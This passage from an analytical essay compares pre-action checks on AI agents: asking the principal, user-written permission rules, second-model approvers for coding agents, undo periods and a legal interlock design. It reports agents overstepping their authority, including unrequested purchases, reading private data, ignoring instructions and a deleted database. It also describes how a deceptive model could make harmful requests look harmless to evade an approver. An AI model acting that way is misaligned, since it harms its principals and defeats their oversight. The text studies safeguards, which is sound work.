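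The survey also provides evidence about C and k. Participants rated needless asking 1.93 on a five-point scale of seriousness, among the mildest of the 23 kinds of failure. They considered failure to ask more serious and harder to notice. An employer who doesn't notice an act can't reverse it, so C stays high even if the funder would have given a refund.

A question helps only if the agent stops in time to ask it, which agents in AuthorizationBench often failed to do.

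### Rules the principal writes beforehand

A principal can avoid repeated questions by writing rules in advance, such as "never spend more than 250 dollars without me". Software then checks each act the agent proposes against the rules and allows it, blocks it or asks the principal.

The software that applies the rule has to sit outside the model, because the model will probably follow an instruction in its prompt but might not. Ignoring an explicit instruction accounted for 13.0% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, yet their participants most often proposed changing the instructions as the remedy.

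Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether ordinary people protect themselves better with rules they write themselves. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant attempted. The other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

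Participants in one group approved or refused each action individually. In a second group, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and sent the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant for a decision. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

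| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of questions | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let through most of the required actions, and participants felt about equally in control.

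The rules did little because most of them only told the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. Participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. The reason for the difference is unclear from the study, partly because these participants saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back to them.

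Even for actions that read private information, where the rule should have been easy, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" rather than "never". Both of those actions were overreaching, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and keeping the choice open must have seemed sensible.

However, an approved action is not necessarily a failure. Yan counted any action that the assigned tasks did not require as overreaching, even if the participant wanted it. One such action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Every participant in the rules group who was asked about the call said yes, so it passes the endorsement test.

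A different result is more troubling for the endorsement test. In 56 cases, the assistant asked about an overreaching action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved the action in 24 of them. What a principal "would have approved if asked beforehand" can therefore depend on whether they are asked a general question in the morning or a specific one at the moment of action.

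The study simulated one day with no real money, and Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar among the randomly assigned participants alone. The study also used hand-checked categories, while a working system has to determine which rule covers each act. When Yan tested a language model on this task, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. The model gave five of ten hard-to-classify tools a different action label when it classified them again.

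### A second AI system that approves or refuses

Automated approvers are already normal for coding agents. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan used one by default.

According to Anthropic, the agent can read files, edit inside the project, and do anything the user's own narrow rules allow without review. Every other act goes to the approver, a separate model that first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about acts it would block. The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which the developers removed so that the agent could not persuade it to make a bad decision. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers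 the matter to a person.

The approver is stricter than agency law because it treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, which leaves little room for implied authority. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the approver should block the cancellation, because the user may have meant a different job.

The approver wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised the act. A better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't solve this problem,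 which courts also face with implied authority.

In the later study with 1,053 testers, the approver stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. The approver's rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Those commands were plainly dangerous, which may be why the approver missed a smaller share of them than the 17% it missed of real oversteps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

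OpenAI has a similar approver for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and must request approval to act outside it. A second agent answers these requests instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the process with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of these actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The approver allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

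The approver refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent was overeager. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the approver does not guarantee security and was not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the harm inside the sandbox, which the approver does not check.

If the approver for the grant fee had the same error rates as Anthropic's, it would let through about 17 of the 100 mistakes in 10,000 payments and hold up about 40 payments that employers wanted. Losses would fall from $40,000 to about $6,800. But nobody has measured these rates on office payments, and copies of one approver may all miss the same mistake on the same night.

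Unlike a judge, the company that built the agent has an interest in the outcome, and it usually also built the approver and decides how often the approver may interrupt customers.

### Time to cancel or undo

Yan suggests another design for reversible acts. The agent announces what it is about to do and starts a countdown. The act goes ahead unless the user cancels it, and the user can undo it for some time afterwards.

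The study did not test this, but it would suit the grant fee rather well. At ten o'clock the agent could schedule the payment for 11:45 and text the employer. The employer could stop the payment if awake, and would not need to do anything to approve it. If the funder also gives refunds, the employer could still recover the money in the morning.

An employer who is asleep during the countdown can't object, so silence doesn't mean the employer approved. The countdown prevents some unwanted payments, but the agent's authority to pay has to come from somewhere else.

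Unlike the other checks, an undo period lets the employer see what an act did before deciding whether to keep it. Its value depends on someone noticing in time. Suppose an unwanted fee costs 10 dollars to reverse within the period and 400 dollars after it, asking first costs 5 dollars, and the agent is 90% sure the employer would approve the fee. If the employer notices half of unwanted fees in time, the average cost of one is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 400 = 205 dollars. The expected loss from acting is a tenth of that, 20.50 dollars, so the agent should still ask first. If the employer notices nine in ten, the average cost falls to 49 dollars and the expected loss to 4.90 dollars, just below the cost of asking.

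At the Cincinnati laboratory, it took three days to find all the damage, so a one-day undo period would have expired before then. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a price list to a competitor, so an email that contains one needs a countdown before it goes out.

### Legal rules built into the system

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, would make advance review a legal institution. A company would enter each AI agent in an independent public register that links the agent to a person or organisation responsible for it. That person or organisation would then approve a set of legal documents for the agent, with some clauses also written as code.

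A component called the legal interlock would check every significant act before it happens. It first confirms that the agent is the registered one. It then compares the act with the clauses and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to the responsible person, or forward the decision to the system that governs the agent or the contract. If the person approves an escalated act, the interlock carries out only that act. It records each verdict with the version of the clause that produced it.

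Ordinary code can check some clauses, such as a spending limit or a list of approved suppliers. For a standard such as "don't mislead customers", a language model would compare the act with the written text. Clauses could also refer to statutes and court decisions, so that the agent's permissions change when the law does. When two companies deal with each other, each would run its own interlock, and some acts would need approval from both.

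Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance", and compare it to an investor who sets the prices at which a broker's computer should buy and sell. The comparison works better for prices than for initiatives, which the clauses may not cover. The agent in their example, which runs an online shop, could stay within its spending limit and deal only with approved partners while misleading customers about prices, if no clause covered that.

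Turning more of the law into code would help only up to a point. Governments have mostly coded rules with definite answers, such as who qualifies for a benefit or how much tax they owe, and most of that work is still at the pilot stage. Whether an employee "reasonably believes" something has no definite answer. The interlock would have to pass that question to a language model or a person, so approvals would again be subject to the model's errors or the person's fatigue.

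The design has some defences against tired reviewers. It records the name of the person who gives each approval, and when escalations surge, it can automatically narrow what the agent may do or bring in a second approver. A component that learns from the responsible person's decisions may add restrictions but never permissions. Blycha and colleagues concede that the design does not cover the quality of the human's judgment.

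These substitutes also rely on combining several checks. If two checks fail independently, the chance that both miss an act is the product of their separate chances of missing it, so several weak checks can together be strong. But in Anthropic's tester study, a second check would have added little. The automated approver missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Using both would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%.

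There are no results for the whole architecture yet, and simulations were still under way in November. The nearest evidence that Blycha and colleagues cite comes from a different system, which controls how models answer questions about public policy rather than how they act. That system improved all four models tested.

### Which functions of a court each check supplies

| Check | Knows the outcome | Hears the other side | Independent decision-maker | Repairs the harm | Guides later cases |
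|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the principal | No | No | No | No | For that principal only |
| The principal's own rules | No | No | No | No | For that principal only |
| Second AI system | No | No | Seldom, since the agent's developer usually supplies it | No | Only if developers update it |
| Delay or undo period | After an undoable act, if effects appear in time | Only if the other side learns of the act and complains | No | Yes, if the act is reversible | No |
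| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | No | Partly, if the other side runs its own check | Partly, through the independent register | No, but it records who is responsible | It can apply court decisions but not make them |

### Acts for which a check may be enough

The gaps in the table matter less for acts such as moving a meeting, filing a receipt or renewing a $20 subscription that the employer can cancel. Everyone knows in advance what these acts will do, so a judge would learn almost nothing from seeing the outcome. Nobody outside the company loses anything, so there is no opposing party to hear. If the employer dislikes the result, a new rule will prevent a repeat, and no published precedent is necessary.

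Hardly anyone would sue over such acts anyway. An approver that misses 17% of oversteps is much better than a lawsuit that never happens.

Preventing harm can also be better than any remedy a court could award, as it would have been for PocketOS's deleted database. A flat prohibition is the most dependable advance rule because the software doesn't have to infer what anyone would want, although it still has to detect the forbidden act. In Yan's study, the "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but they also blocked 11 required actions because they allowed no exceptions.

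Medicine offers some support for replacing court review with agreement and good procedure. After An NHS Trust v Y, doctors and relatives can withdraw artificial feeding without going to court if they agree. It seems odd to demand more for a lower-stakes decision, such as one about a subscription. But the professional guidance that doctors must follow developed from years of court decisions, and anyone who disagrees can still go to court.

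### What a reviewer lacks before the act

When an act affects outsiders, a principal's approval is worth much less. Every check described here except the legal architecture would have relied on OpenAI, its rules or its software to decide whether the OpenAI agent could enter the Medicare portal, without consulting Services Australia. The legal architecture would have given the agency a say only if the agency ran its own interlock or refused unregistered agents. Outsiders usually don't know about an act beforehand, so they can't object to it in time.

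A reviewer must also rely on what the agent shows them. An employer who sees "pay 400-dollar filing fee" can't tell that the agent overlooked a fee waiver for small companies. In a later dispute, the employer could produce the funder's rules and question the provider about what the agent had read. Checking every payment that thoroughly would take longer than the two hours available.

A check before the act is also made without knowledge of the outcome, which sometimes shows that the question was wrong. The employer and the agent might both ask only whether 400 dollars is too much, and learn afterwards that submitting the application committed the company to two years of reporting. A developer can use such outcomes to improve the check, as Anthropic did with its approver, but that helps only later customers.

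Precedent may be the hardest thing to replace. Anthropic's approver makes most of its mistakes in judging what a user's words cover, a question on which courts have published reasoned decisions for centuries. A lawyer can read those decisions, compare the facts and argue that one was wrong. When the approver refuses a payment, it gives the agent a reason, but that reason binds nobody, and no one has to explain the change if the approver allows the same payment the next day.

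A developer could supply some of this by publishing a selection of difficult cases with reasons and letting customers challenge them. That still wouldn't settle what the provider owes an injured customer. When a payment passes a check but does harm, a court may also have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the check. A company that let an automated approver alone review changes to its main database would have trouble showing that this was reasonable, because Anthropic had told it to review such changes itself.
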